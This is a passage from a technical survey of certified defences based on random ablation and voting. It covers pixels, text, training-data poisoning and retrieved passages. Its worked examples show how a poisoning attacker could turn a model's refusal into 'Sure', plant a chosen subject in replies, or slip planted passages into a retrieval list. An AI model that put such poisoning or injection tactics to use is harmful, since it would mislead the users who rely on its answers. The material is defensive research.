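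For the top class, this argument gives the second test again, p_A − p_B > 2Δ. Jia and colleagues then prove that no test based only on the shares can certify more pixels. If the test fails for some ρ, there is a base model with exactly the same shares for which an attack on ρ pixels makes A lose or tie, and the shares alone can't rule that model out.

Their version's one small gain comes from rounding. Every true share is a whole number of samples divided by C(d, k), so the system may round its lower bound for A up to the next possible value and its upper bound for B down. With more than 10⁷³ samples, rounding changes almost nothing, and Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

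The earlier five-pixel image with k = 2 is small enough to construct a worst case by hand. Pixel 1 is white, and the attacker turns it black, which contaminates four of the ten samples. When pixel 1 is visible, the base model returns "cat" if the pixel is white and "dog" if it is black. When pixel 1 is hidden, the model returns "dog" for two of the six remaining pairs of positions and "cat" for the other four.

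| Visible pixels | Number of samples | Answer on the clean image | Answer on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 and any other | 4 | cat | dog |
| 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, or 3 and 5 | 4 | cat | cat |
| 2 and 3, or 4 and 5 | 2 | dog | dog |
| Votes for cat | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Changing a single pixel turns a vote of 8 to 2 into 4 to 6. The certificate gives this image a radius of 0 because the lead of 0.6 is less than 2Δ = 0.8, and the base model above shows that a larger radius would be wrong. A vote of 9 to 1 could still become a tie. Only a unanimous vote is safe, because the attacker can then win at most four of the ten samples.

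Another base model could return "dog" for the same two pairs of positions and "cat" for all others, whatever colour the pixels are. Its vote is also 8 to 2, but no attack can change that vote. The certificate uses only the vote, so it gives this model a radius of 0 as well. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) defines a tight bound as one that some base model consistent with the vote attains. The ablation certificate is tight in this sense, though it may still be very loose for the network in use.

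The certificate is probably loose for most trained networks. The proof by Jia and colleagues chooses one alteration and designs the base model around it, as the table does with pixel 1. A network that learned from random fragments is unlikely to let one pixel overrule the other 44, but this is not guaranteed. To certify more for the same vote, a system has to estimate the vote more precisely, use some fact about the base model, or assume a more restricted attacker.

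### Keeping the correct label among the top three

A weaker guarantee can also cover more images. Jia and colleagues extended the certificate to guarantee only that the correct label stays among the three classes with the most votes. On ImageNet, they certified 69.2% of test images against an attacker who alters five pixels, compared with 60.8% for the top class alone. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 78.0% and 63.6%. A certificate based on Gaussian noise, with its L2 radius converted into a number of pixels, covered only 9.0% of ImageNet images for the top three classes.

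The weaker guarantee is easier to certify because the attacker has to raise three rivals above the correct label with the same contaminated samples. Suppose the correct label has 40% of the votes, its three closest rivals have 20%, 10% and 10%, and Δ is 0.15. The attack could lower the correct label to 25% and raise the strongest rival to 35%, so there is no certificate for the top class. But the three rivals together can reach at most 55%, an average of about 18%, so at least one must stay below 25% and the correct label remains in the top three. Jia and colleagues show that this certificate is almost tight, since no proof based on the vote alone could extend it by more than one pixel.

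### Better use of the sampled votes

The theorem assumes exact vote shares, and a system that estimates them from samples certifies less. Jia and colleagues bounded the shares of all classes at once so that they could use the second test. This made the bounds looser, but the second test more than made up for the loss. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, certified accuracy at five pixels rose from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet and from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10.

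The gain can be much larger when the base model sees fewer pixels. In the original MNIST experiments, keeping 25 pixels gave a median radius of 5. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, applied Jia and colleagues' version with k = 25 and obtained a median radius of 10 at almost the same accuracy (93%). At this setting, the votes for wrong digits are spread over several classes, which increases the radius only under the second test. If the leader has 66% of the votes and the runner-up 8%, the first test certifies 5 pixels and the second certifies 10.

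Once the estimates are close to the true shares, further samples add almost nothing, because the limit that Jia and colleagues proved remains.

### Fixed groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the sampling error. They divide the pixels into T fixed, non-overlapping groups and train a separate small network on each, so an altered pixel can change at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the leader's margin over a rival by at most two, so the certified radius is half the margin, rounded down. Computing the exact vote takes only T runs, so the guarantee holds with certainty instead of 95% or 99.9% confidence. Unlike a fixed list of random samples, the groups may be public, because every pixel occurs in exactly one of them.

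Disjoint groups let altered pixels affect a slightly larger share of the votes than random sampling would, so they do not explain the gain. For MNIST, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 60 groups of about 13 pixels, so twelve altered pixels can affect 12 of the 60 votes, or 20%. If the system drew 13 pixels at random each time, about 18% of the samples would include at least one of the twelve.

The choice of pixels matters much more. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each network pixels spaced at regular intervals across the image. This raised certified accuracy by up to 11.9 percentage points on MNIST and 15.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with random groups of pixels. Each network also receives the same pixel positions in training and in use.

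They enlarged the certificate further by counting the votes in a run-off election. The two classes with the most votes go through to a second round, in which every network chooses between them according to its scores, so networks that had preferred a third class also contribute. To change the result, the attacker must either make another class win the second round or push the original winner out of the top two in the first. On MNIST, the median radius was 9 with the simple vote, 10 with improved ablation and 12 with the run-off. On CIFAR-10, the run-off raised the median from 11 to 13.

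The larger radii come with lower accuracy, as the best setting of each method shows.

| Method | MNIST: median radius | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: median radius | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ablation, first test (Levine and Feizi) | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Random ablation, second test (Jia and colleagues) | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
| Fixed groups with run-off (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

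Fixed groups compare more favourably with random ablation at the same radius. With settings that give a median radius of 10 pixels, they reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10, well above random ablation. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 7 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds.

The method moves much of the computation to training. On a single machine, the settings with the largest radii took about ten times as long to train as one ablation model. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test on ImageNet. Unlike ablation, the method also gives a guarantee against an attacker who controls certain pixels in all the training images as well as in the test image, because those pixels reach only the networks that use them.

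### Knowledge of the base model

The 31-pixel experiment suggests that the base model often gives the right answer on contaminated samples, and a proof that could count on this would certify more. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) distinguishes a smoothed model's "perfect" certificate, which depends on its actual base model, from the usual certificate, which is weaker because it relies on limited queries. The paper proposes querying the base model under additional kinds of noise, used only to analyse the model and not to make predictions. Each further measurement rules out some of the base models that were consistent with the first vote.

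Another approach is to assume a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the base model's output can change as its input changes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this assumption to derive a larger certified radius for Gaussian noise, and offers the result as an explanation of why smoothed models resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee. The result does not apply directly to ablation, where an attacker can change a pixel by its full range, such as from black to white. A limit on the effect of small changes gives less protection against such large ones.

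Sometimes the structure of the base model shows that an altered input can't affect the answer. A graph neural network classifies a node in a network, such as a person in a social network, from messages that travel along the links. If the system deletes links at random, the attacker's node will have no path to the node being classified in some samples, so it can't influence the answer even though it is still in the sample. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes how Scholten and colleagues counted such samples as clean, which lowers Δ and raises the radius without changing the vote. This doesn't work for an ordinary image network, because any visible pixel may affect the answer.

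Pal and colleagues replaced the neural network with a classifier simple enough to analyse completely. It stores boxes, each with a class label. A box specifies a range of values for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside their ranges. The classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

The certificate follows from the distances. An altered pixel can move the image one step further from the nearest box and one step closer to the nearest box with a different label, so it can shrink the gap between the two distances by up to two. If those boxes are 20 and 47 pixels away, the gap is 27. Thirteen altered pixels can reduce it by at most 26, so the label stays the same.

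This classifier, called Box-NN, has the median radius of 13 on MNIST mentioned earlier. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small grey images of clothing, its median radius is 22, compared with 16 for random ablation. At small radii, its certified accuracy is lower than that of the best ablation settings, so it is a poor choice against an attacker who can alter only two or three pixels.

Good boxes are hard to learn. Moving the edge of a range slightly usually leaves every distance unchanged, so training has no gradient to follow. Pal and colleagues therefore substituted a smoother measure, and started from boxes drawn around individual training images. Box-NN also lacks the main attraction of randomised smoothing, which is that it works with any network.

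Nobody can analyse a large language model in this way, but using one as the base model may produce larger majorities to begin with. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies detectors of harmful requests against an attacker who changes a few tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. A detector built on GPT-4o, using random token replacement rather than ablation, had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. Models that recognised the randomised requests more reliably tended to have larger radii. The certificates came relatively close to human annotators' estimate of how much of a request can change before its meaning does, so how loose the black-box bound is depends on the kind of input.

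### Attackers confined to a patch

The certificates so far let the attacker alter a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. A sticker on a road sign alters many more pixels, but all in one place. Levine and Feizi's work on patches showed that a certificate can exploit this. Each sample keeps a single vertical column of the image, s pixels wide, instead of scattered pixels, and hides the rest.

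An m × m patch touches a column of width s in m + s − 1 of the possible positions. If the image is w pixels wide and columns wrap around at the edge, there are w positions, so

Δ = (m + s − 1)/w.

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. With columns of width 4 and a 5 × 5 patch, Δ is 8/32 = 0.25, and every sample contains 4 × 32 = 128 pixels. Ordinary ablation has to treat the patch as 25 arbitrary pixels, and could keep only about 11 pixels at the same Δ. The base model therefore receives far more pixels with column ablation for the same risk of contamination. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, but columns gave better certificates.

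There are only 32 columns, so the system can run the base model on all of them and obtain the exact vote. On CIFAR-10, this certified 57.36% of validation images, whereas estimating the vote shares by random sampling and using the first test certified 50.38%. On MNIST, the figures were 22.20% and 16.32%.

With exact votes, the base model can also abstain on a column without making the estimates worse. Many columns of a digit image are entirely black, and a forced answer on such a column is usually wrong. Letting the model abstain, or vote for several classes at once, raised the MNIST figure to 53.22%. The change made little difference on CIFAR-10, where every column contains some part of the scene.

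The test results for the best settings were as follows.

| Benchmark | Patch size | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet | 42 × 42 | 44.6% | 13.9% |

Levine and Feizi could certify at most 13.3% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary pixel ablation. Hammoudeh and Lowd later got 28.2% from the original test and 36.4% from Jia and colleagues' version, still well below the column method. An earlier certified defence against patches, which tracks the range of possible values through every layer of the network, reached 30.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.4% on MNIST, where it did better than columns. The ImageNet result is low, but a 42 × 42 patch covers 1,764 pixels, whereas the median certificate against scattered pixels was 16.

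The guarantee depends heavily on the shape of the patch. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared all rectangles of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and found that the certified accuracy of the column method ranged from 72.7% to zero. With columns four pixels wide, a vertical strip one pixel wide touches only 4 of the 32 columns, while a horizontal strip of the same size touches 27, too many for the vote to certify any image. Their own method certified 41.6% of images against 24 altered pixels in any arrangement, including several separate patches.

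A patch certificate gives no protection against an attacker who is not confined to a patch. When Levine and Feizi tested their column method on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who changes every pixel very slightly, it was less accurate than an undefended network.

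## Removing words or training examples instead of pixels

The proof of the vote bound also works for units other than pixels. It requires an input made of d units, samples that each depend only on the k units they keep, and a vote over those samples. An attacker who alters ρ units can shift any answer's share of the vote by at most Δ, the contamination probability. The units can be words, provided the attacker only replaces words and does not add or remove any. They can also be training examples, in which case each sample is a small training set and the model trained on it casts one vote.

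### Hiding most of a text

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies ablation to text classifiers in a method called RanMASK. It replaces each hidden word with a mask symbol and uses a language model as the base model. Earlier certificates for text covered only attackers who swap words for synonyms from a list the defender knows in advance. RanMASK needs no list, because each replaced word counts as one change whether the attacker chose a synonym, an unrelated word or a misspelling such as "fo0tba1l".

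Because texts differ in length, RanMASK hides a fixed share of the words rather than keeping a fixed number. The table gives results for two benchmarks. In AG News, the model sorts short news articles into four topics, and in SST-2, it classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The base model was RoBERTa, and each certificate used 5,000 samples at 95% confidence.

| Words hidden | AG News: accuracy | AG News: median radius | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: median radius |
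|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | not reported | not reported |

On AG News, the system identified the correct topic for 91.1% of articles with 90% of the words masked. RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT learned language by predicting words hidden behind the same mask symbol, so they already treat it as an unknown word and can infer some of what is missing from context. An image network has to learn what NULL means from scratch. Zeng and colleagues then trained the classifier further on texts masked at the rate used in the vote.

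Their radii, however, rely on a shortcut in counting lost votes. The pixel proof counts every contaminated sample as lost, whereas Zeng and colleagues subtract only those that the base model had assigned to the leading class, since an attacker can't take away a vote the class never had. This is correct if the number of such samples is known for the words the attacker picks. They estimate that number by averaging over randomly picked words, which gives roughly the leading class's overall share of the vote, but a real attacker would pick the most damaging words.

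The shortcut can produce a false certificate. A ten-word text with k = 2 has 45 possible samples, and each word appears in nine of them. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one wins 30 of the 45 votes. The shortcut assumes that the correct class also wins two thirds of the nine samples containing any given word, so replacing that word loses it six votes. This leaves a majority of 24 and yields a certificate. But if the base model was right on all nine samples containing the replaced word, the correct class can lose nine votes and fall to 21, which changes the answer.

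Because this assumption fails, the radii in the table are estimates, not strict guarantees. For a 40-word article with 90% of the words hidden, the strict test certifies robustness to five replaced words only if the leading class has more than 92.7% of the vote, whereas the shortcut requires 87.3%. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, reran RanMASK on the full AG News test set at this mask rate and obtained a median radius of 4 instead of 5.

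Zeng and colleagues also attacked their classifiers and found that the voting method can make a weak defence look strong. Hiding only 5% of the words certifies practically nothing, yet a version of RanMASK with this setting still classified 68.6% of AG News articles correctly under TextFooler, an attack that searches for damaging synonyms. Accuracy was only 13.2% when the system averaged the base model's graded scores instead of counting whole votes. TextFooler looks for words whose replacement slightly lowers the correct class's score, and counting whole votes hides these small changes. The researchers therefore recommend averaging scores when testing this kind of defence.

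### Short texts, and texts that hinge on one word

When the system hides 80% of a 20-word SST-2 sentence, four words remain. If the attacker replaces three words, 51% of the samples contain at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote can certify at most two replacements. A 40-word news article also keeps four words when the system hides 90%, and the limit rises to six replacements. An MNIST digit remains readable with 6% of its pixels, but 6% of a 20-word sentence is about one word. Even when the system keeps only one word (k = 1), the method can't certify replacements of half the words, so a two-word text can't have a certificate because one replacement already changes half of it.

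Length is only part of the explanation. CERT-ED's rerun of RanMASK included two benchmarks whose texts average about 230 words, IMDB film reviews and a set of emails to be classified as spam or not. With 90% of the words hidden, the median radius was 2 for the reviews and 6 for the emails. With 95% hidden, the radius for emails rose to 11 at 96% accuracy, while accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. A spam email contains many signs that it is spam, and most samples keep some of them. A review's verdict may depend on a single word, such as "love" or "not", which is missing from 95% of the samples.

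For such texts, a larger radius might not even be desirable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, point out that replacing "likes" with "loves" or "hates" changes only one word of a sentence. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 on that sentence must give the same answer for all three versions, so it is wrong about at least one. This hardly matters for images, since changing eight pixels rarely turns one digit into another, but the radius for text has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same within it.

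*RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking to the models that rank search results, where an attacker edits a document to move it up the list. But an attacker who writes web pages can also add words.

### When the attacker inserts a word

Suppose the attacker changes "the film is a delight" to "the new film is a delight". Every word from "film" onwards moves one place to the right, so a comparison by position finds a difference almost everywhere. The L0 distance isn't defined, because the last word has no counterpart in the original. Masking the inserted word doesn't help, because masking preserves length and a masked copy of a six-word text can never equal a masked copy of a five-word one. No RanMASK certificate covers even one inserted word, since the proof depends on masked samples common to both texts and there are none.

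The right measure for such attacks is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, which is 1 in the example. RS-Del certifies edit distance by deleting each word independently with probability q and closing the gaps, so that deletions leave no mark. If it deletes "new", the remaining text is exactly a sample of the original text.

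The bound follows from three cases. If the attacker inserted r words, the system deletes all of them with probability q^r, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as a sample of the original. The leading class therefore keeps at least q^r · p_A of the vote. If the attacker removed r words, the argument runs in the other direction: with probability q^r, the system would have deleted those words from the original anyway. If the attacker replaced r words, the two texts produce matching samples whenever the system deletes all r, so the class keeps at least

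p_A − (1 − q^r).

Replacement allows the greatest loss of the three kinds of edit, and Huang and colleagues prove that the same expression covers any mixture of r edits. The certificate therefore holds if this expression exceeds one half, which is the first test from the pixel proof with Δ = 1 − q^r. For q = 0.9 and a vote of 95%, it certifies up to five edits.

The general proof compares the two texts using their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that both contain in the same order. The resulting bound isn't tight, unlike the pixel bound. The usual worst-case argument would require tracking every way in which different deletions can leave the same words behind, and nobody has found a practical way to do this for sequences.

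Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the units are the bytes of a program and attackers routinely insert new ones. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the detector was 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% without protection, and had a median radius of 137 bytes. At this deletion rate, the formula allows a radius of at most 138 bytes, even for a unanimous vote. The other deletion rates they tried on this benchmark also gave medians at or near the maximum the formula allows, so the certificate is limited mainly by the proof rather than the detector. Although 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, a radius of that size is still relevant because 83% of the matches produced by a widely used set of malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, few enough for an attacker to change.

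For text, CERT-ED adapts the method to more than two classes by using the top class's lead over the runner-up. On a benchmark of satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, deletion certified a median of 8 edits at 92.1% accuracy, while masking certified 7 replacements at 90.1%. On the much shorter AG News articles, deletion certified 3 edits and masking 4 replacements at the same rate of 90%. Huang and colleagues suggest that mask symbols help in short texts by preserving the positions of the surviving words, but confuse the model when there are hundreds of them. Deletion was also about three times faster because it gives the base model less text to process.

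Longer texts tolerate more deletion, which suggests using a different deletion rate for each length. That complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows for this, and reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra word in the radius multiplies that number by about a million, so adding only five words, from 6 to 11 replaced words in the CERT-ED figures for emails, has the same effect.

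### A large language model as the base model

RanMASK fine-tunes its base model on masked text, which a user of a commercial language model usually can't do. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, therefore try to give the model samples it can process without extra training. They have a language model shorten the input to its most important words. They then create each sample by replacing some of these words with synonyms from a dictionary, discard samples whose meaning seems to have changed, and take a vote among the rest.

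With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius on AG News was 3.51 words, compared with 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. It was 1.58 against 1.24 on SST-2, and 1.16 against 0.80 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. An earlier method, SelfDenoise, uses a language model to fill the gaps in every sample, and using a dictionary instead made the procedure about 6.8 times faster. But the language model must still classify 1,000 samples for each input, while an unprotected system calls it only once.

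Several of these steps conflict with the conditions of the proof. The formula for Δ counts a sample as clean if it hides every altered word. CluCERT replaces a hidden word with one of its synonyms, so if the attacker changes "good" to "bad", the substitute changes too and the sample isn't clean. The radius also counts words in the shortened text, and one edit to the original could change which words remain. Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the substitutes preserve meaning, and any value below 1 would enlarge the radius. A guarantee would need a proof that the factor holds for every possible attack. The results are better read as measurements of stability under synonym changes than as certificates.

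Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples can be enough, with little loss of radius or accuracy, so fewer model calls may be needed. They also sort free-form answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into groups with the same meaning, because such answers seldom match word for word and so can't be counted directly. The certificate then covers the class, not the wording, and requires a limit on how often the sorting goes wrong.

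### Voting among models trained on different examples

The same counting works against data poisoning, with the d training examples as the units. Two defences from 2021 differ in how they divide these examples among the voting models.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2021), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed bagging, an old technique that trains many models on small random subsets of the data and lets them vote. Each subset consists of k draws, and the same example may come up more than once. If the attacker altered ρ of the d examples, one draw misses them with probability 1 − ρ/d, so a whole subset is clean with probability (1 − ρ/d)^k. The contamination probability is therefore

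Δ = 1 − (1 − ρ/d)^k,

and both tests apply as before.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training set into S disjoint parts and trains one model on each, so one poisoned example can change only one model's vote. This fails if adding an example moves others to different parts, the same problem that an inserted word causes, so the method assigns each example to a part by its content rather than its position in the list. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Replacing an example counts as two changes because the old and new examples may belong to different parts.

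Let n_A be the number of votes for the leading answer and n_B the number for the runner-up. As with fixed groups of pixels, each change can narrow the gap between them by at most two, so the answer is safe against ρ changes as long as

n_A − n_B > 2ρ.

Suppose 1,000 models give 620 votes to A, 240 to B and the rest to other answers. If each change moves one vote from A to B, A still leads by 431 to 429 after 189 changes, and the two are tied after 190. The certified radius is therefore 189, or 190 if the rule for breaking ties favours A.

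### Random subsets or disjoint parts

To compare the two designs, suppose there are 50,000 training examples and each model is trained on 50 of them. In the disjoint design, an attacker can corrupt one vote with each poisoned example. The radii below come from the formulas above, with ties counted as losses.

| Shares of the leader and runner-up | Random subsets, exact shares | Random subsets, 1,000 models, 99.9% confidence | Disjoint parts, 1,000 models |
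|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 688 | 674 | 499 |
| 62% and 24% | 210 | about 150 | 189 |

Random subsets can in principle certify against more poisoned examples than disjoint subsets can, because several poisoned examples sometimes land in the same random subset and spoil only one vote between them. With disjoint subsets, the attacker can place each poisoned example in a different subset. But nobody can train a model on every possible random subset, so bagging has to estimate the vote shares from the models it has. When the vote is close, the allowance for sampling error lowers the certified number of poisoned examples by more than the use of random subsets raises it. Training more models would reduce this error but require proportionately more computation.

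The disjoint design uses each example once, so all the models together process no more training data than one ordinary model. As with fixed groups of pixels, its guarantee is certain and the division of the data can be public. Bagging's guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. Because the same trained models answer every question, an operator who wants all the certificates to hold at once must set a higher confidence level for each. Both designs run every model for each question.

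The size of the subsets involves the same trade-off as the number of visible pixels, since a model trained on 50 examples is usually inaccurate. Levine and Feizi found a way to avoid this problem when the attacker alters only the labels. Because the images are then trustworthy, a network can first learn useful features from all of them without labels. The model for each subset then only has to learn how those features relate to the classes.

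### Exact certificates against flipped labels

The vote-gap rule assumes that one poisoned example can change a model's vote to whatever the attacker wants. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand.

They can do so because a neural network with infinitely wide layers behaves like a simpler method that compares a new image with every training image. With two classes and one of the training settings they use, the sign of a sum over the training set decides the class. Each example contributes its label (+1 or −1) multiplied by its similarity to the new image. Suppose five examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 8. Flipping the first label changes its contribution from 3 to −3 and lowers the total to 2. Flipping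 the second label as well lowers the total to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip can change it, so the radius is exactly 1. In general, the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first, which makes the true radius easy to find.

For an ensemble, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label flips it takes to move each model's vote to each other class, then find the combination with the fewest flips that changes the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble withstood a median of 219 flipped labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000, counting only correctly classified images. The vote-gap rule could never certify more than five flips for ten models. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

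Using many parts was meant to give larger certificates, but in these experiments it made the system less robust. A single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi had certified no image beyond 500. Dividing the data seems to make robustness easy to prove without necessarily creating it. However, the result depends on training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that more parts did help when they used little regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting individual examples too closely.

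These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output approaches the theoretical output as its layers widen, but never matches it. The method also assumes that the attacker leaves the images alone, so it gives no protection against poisoned documents or altered images.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates its answer one token at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and each token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split a dataset into disjoint parts, train one model on each, and choose each token by a vote among the models. They distinguish stability, which guarantees that poisoning can't change the output at all, from validity, which guarantees only that poisoning can't induce a particular harmful output, though it may change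 the wording in other ways.

A vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request shows the difference. Suppose 20 models cast 11 votes for "Sorry", 7 for "I", 2 for "Unfortunately" and none for "Sure". An attacker who changes three votes from "Sorry" to "I" changes the output, but the model may still refuse. For "Sure" to win outright, it has to overtake both "Sorry" and "I". Six changed votes produce at best a three-way tie at 6, so the attacker needs seven. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number for any target token by always taking votes from whichever answers currently lead.

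The certified radius of a token sequence is the smallest radius at any position. If the attacker can't change the first token, the models vote on the second given the same prefix as they would without the attack, and so on. The models therefore have to agree on each token before any of them can continue.

The two guarantees differ widely in practice. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless replies into 20 parts and trained a small language model, OLMo-1B, on each. An average of 6.1 tokens at the start of a reply were provably stable against one poisoned example, and 1.4 against five. To test validity, they chose an unsafe reply from the dataset as the attacker's target and gave the models its beginning. The attacker provably couldn't obtain the complete continuation, and the certified horizon averaged 20.8 tokens against one poisoned example and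 19.3 against five. The sampling settings differed slightly between the two tests, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

Validity covers only the harmful texts that the defender lists. If the list contains "mix bleach with ammonia", the certificate doesn't exclude "combine ammonia and bleach". The guarantee is more useful where the possible outputs are few and exact, as when a model selects a software tool. For this task, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 100 examples each. In the median test case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to induce a different valid tool call, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before training, so the guarantee may protect a wrong choice just as strongly as a right one. A response took 150 seconds on a single graphics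 card, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

They also tested the 20-model ensembles against an actual attack that poisoned a tenth of the preference data to plant a chosen subject, such as Tesla, in the replies. That is far more than the nine poisoned examples that 20 votes can certify against under the vote-gap rule. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single OLMo-1B model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. The certificate therefore appears very loose for this attack, though a stronger attack might well succeed more often.

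## Applying the bound to a short list of retrieved passages

A retrieval system hands the language model a list of passages, and the vote bound applies to that list if each passage counts as one unit. Suppose the list has d passages and the attacker controls at most ρ of them. The system puts random samples of k passages to the model with the question and takes a vote. Samples that contain a planted passage make up at most a share

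Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

of the total. As Levine and Feizi proved for pixels, an attack can move any answer's share of the vote by at most Δ.

A single altered unit appears in k/d of the samples. For an MNIST digit with 45 of 784 pixels visible, that is 5.7%. For a list of ten passages, it is at least 10%, and it rises to 20% if each sample contains two passages. But a passage holds far more information than a pixel, and one good passage often answers a question by itself, so k can be as small as 1 or 2.

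### The largest radius a list allows

If all the clean samples agree, their answer wins as long as they make up more than half of the total, that is, if

C(d−ρ, k) > ½ · C(d, k).

The defence in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compares subsets of retrieved texts, relies on the same condition. The next table gives the largest ρ that satisfies this condition. The list lengths are realistic, because *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 documents as the usual maximum and tests its own defence with 10 and 50.

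| Passages per sample (k) | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With d = 10 retrieved passages and k = 2 kept at a time, there are 45 possible pairs. If two passages are planted, the eight clean ones form 28 pairs, or 62% of the total. If three are planted, the seven clean ones form only 21 pairs, or 47%, which is less than half, so the radius is 2.

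When d = 20 and k = 5, each sample hides 15 of the 20 passages, so it misses one planted passage with probability 15/20. If it misses the first, it misses a second with probability 14/19, and if it misses both, it misses a third with probability 13/18. Multiplying these probabilities gives a clean share of 75% for one planted passage, 55.3% for two and 39.9% for three, so the radius is again 2.

The result at d = 10 and k = 5 is zero because the samples are evenly split, with 126 of the 252 possible samples containing the planted passage. In general, a system can withstand one planted passage only if each sample contains less than half of the list. Tan and colleagues also build this limit into their algorithm.

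These radii are upper limits, and an operator may only be able to certify a smaller radius from a particular vote. Suppose two of ten passages are planted, all 28 clean pairs say "Mount Everest" and all 17 contaminated pairs say "Mount Fuji". The system returns the right answer, but the operator doesn't know which pairs are clean and sees only a vote of 28 to 17. A certificate for ρ = 2 under the first test requires 40 of the 45 votes, so that 23 remain after a loss of 17. The operator therefore can't prove that the defence worked on this list. Such a proof is mainly possible when there is no attack or the attack has changed few answers.

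### Running every subset

An image has far too many possible samples to run them all, but ten passages form only 45 pairs, so running every pair takes 45 calls to the model. A system that does this knows the vote without sampling error, provided the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Xiang and colleagues ensure this by having the model choose the most probable token at every step. If the model picks tokens at random, the vote shares become probabilities again and the system has to estimate them.

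Enumeration soon requires a lot of computation. A list of 20 passages has 190 pairs but 15,504 sets of five, and a list of 50 has 2,118,760 sets of five. Tan and colleagues enumerate every subset when there are at most 200, and otherwise draw 200 at random. Their method compares numerical representations of the subsets and runs the language model only once, so it needs much less computation per subset than a vote. Even so, with three passages per subset and every subset included, the time per question rose from 6 seconds for a list of 8 to 68 seconds for a list of 16. Sampling cut the 68 seconds to 11. Their guarantee also differs from the one derived here, because it limits how far the combined representation can shift but doesn't ensure that the answer stays the same.

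Certifying a vote can take few samples. Once a first batch has picked the candidate answer, 56 further samples that all agree are enough to certify it against two planted passages at d = 20 and k = 5 with 95% confidence, and 11 are enough for one planted passage. However, this certificate applies to the exact vote over all 15,504 subsets. If two planted passages changed the answer from every subset that included either of them, the candidate answer would lead that vote by 55.3% to 44.7%, and a system that drew only 56 samples would fail to find a majority for it about one time in four.

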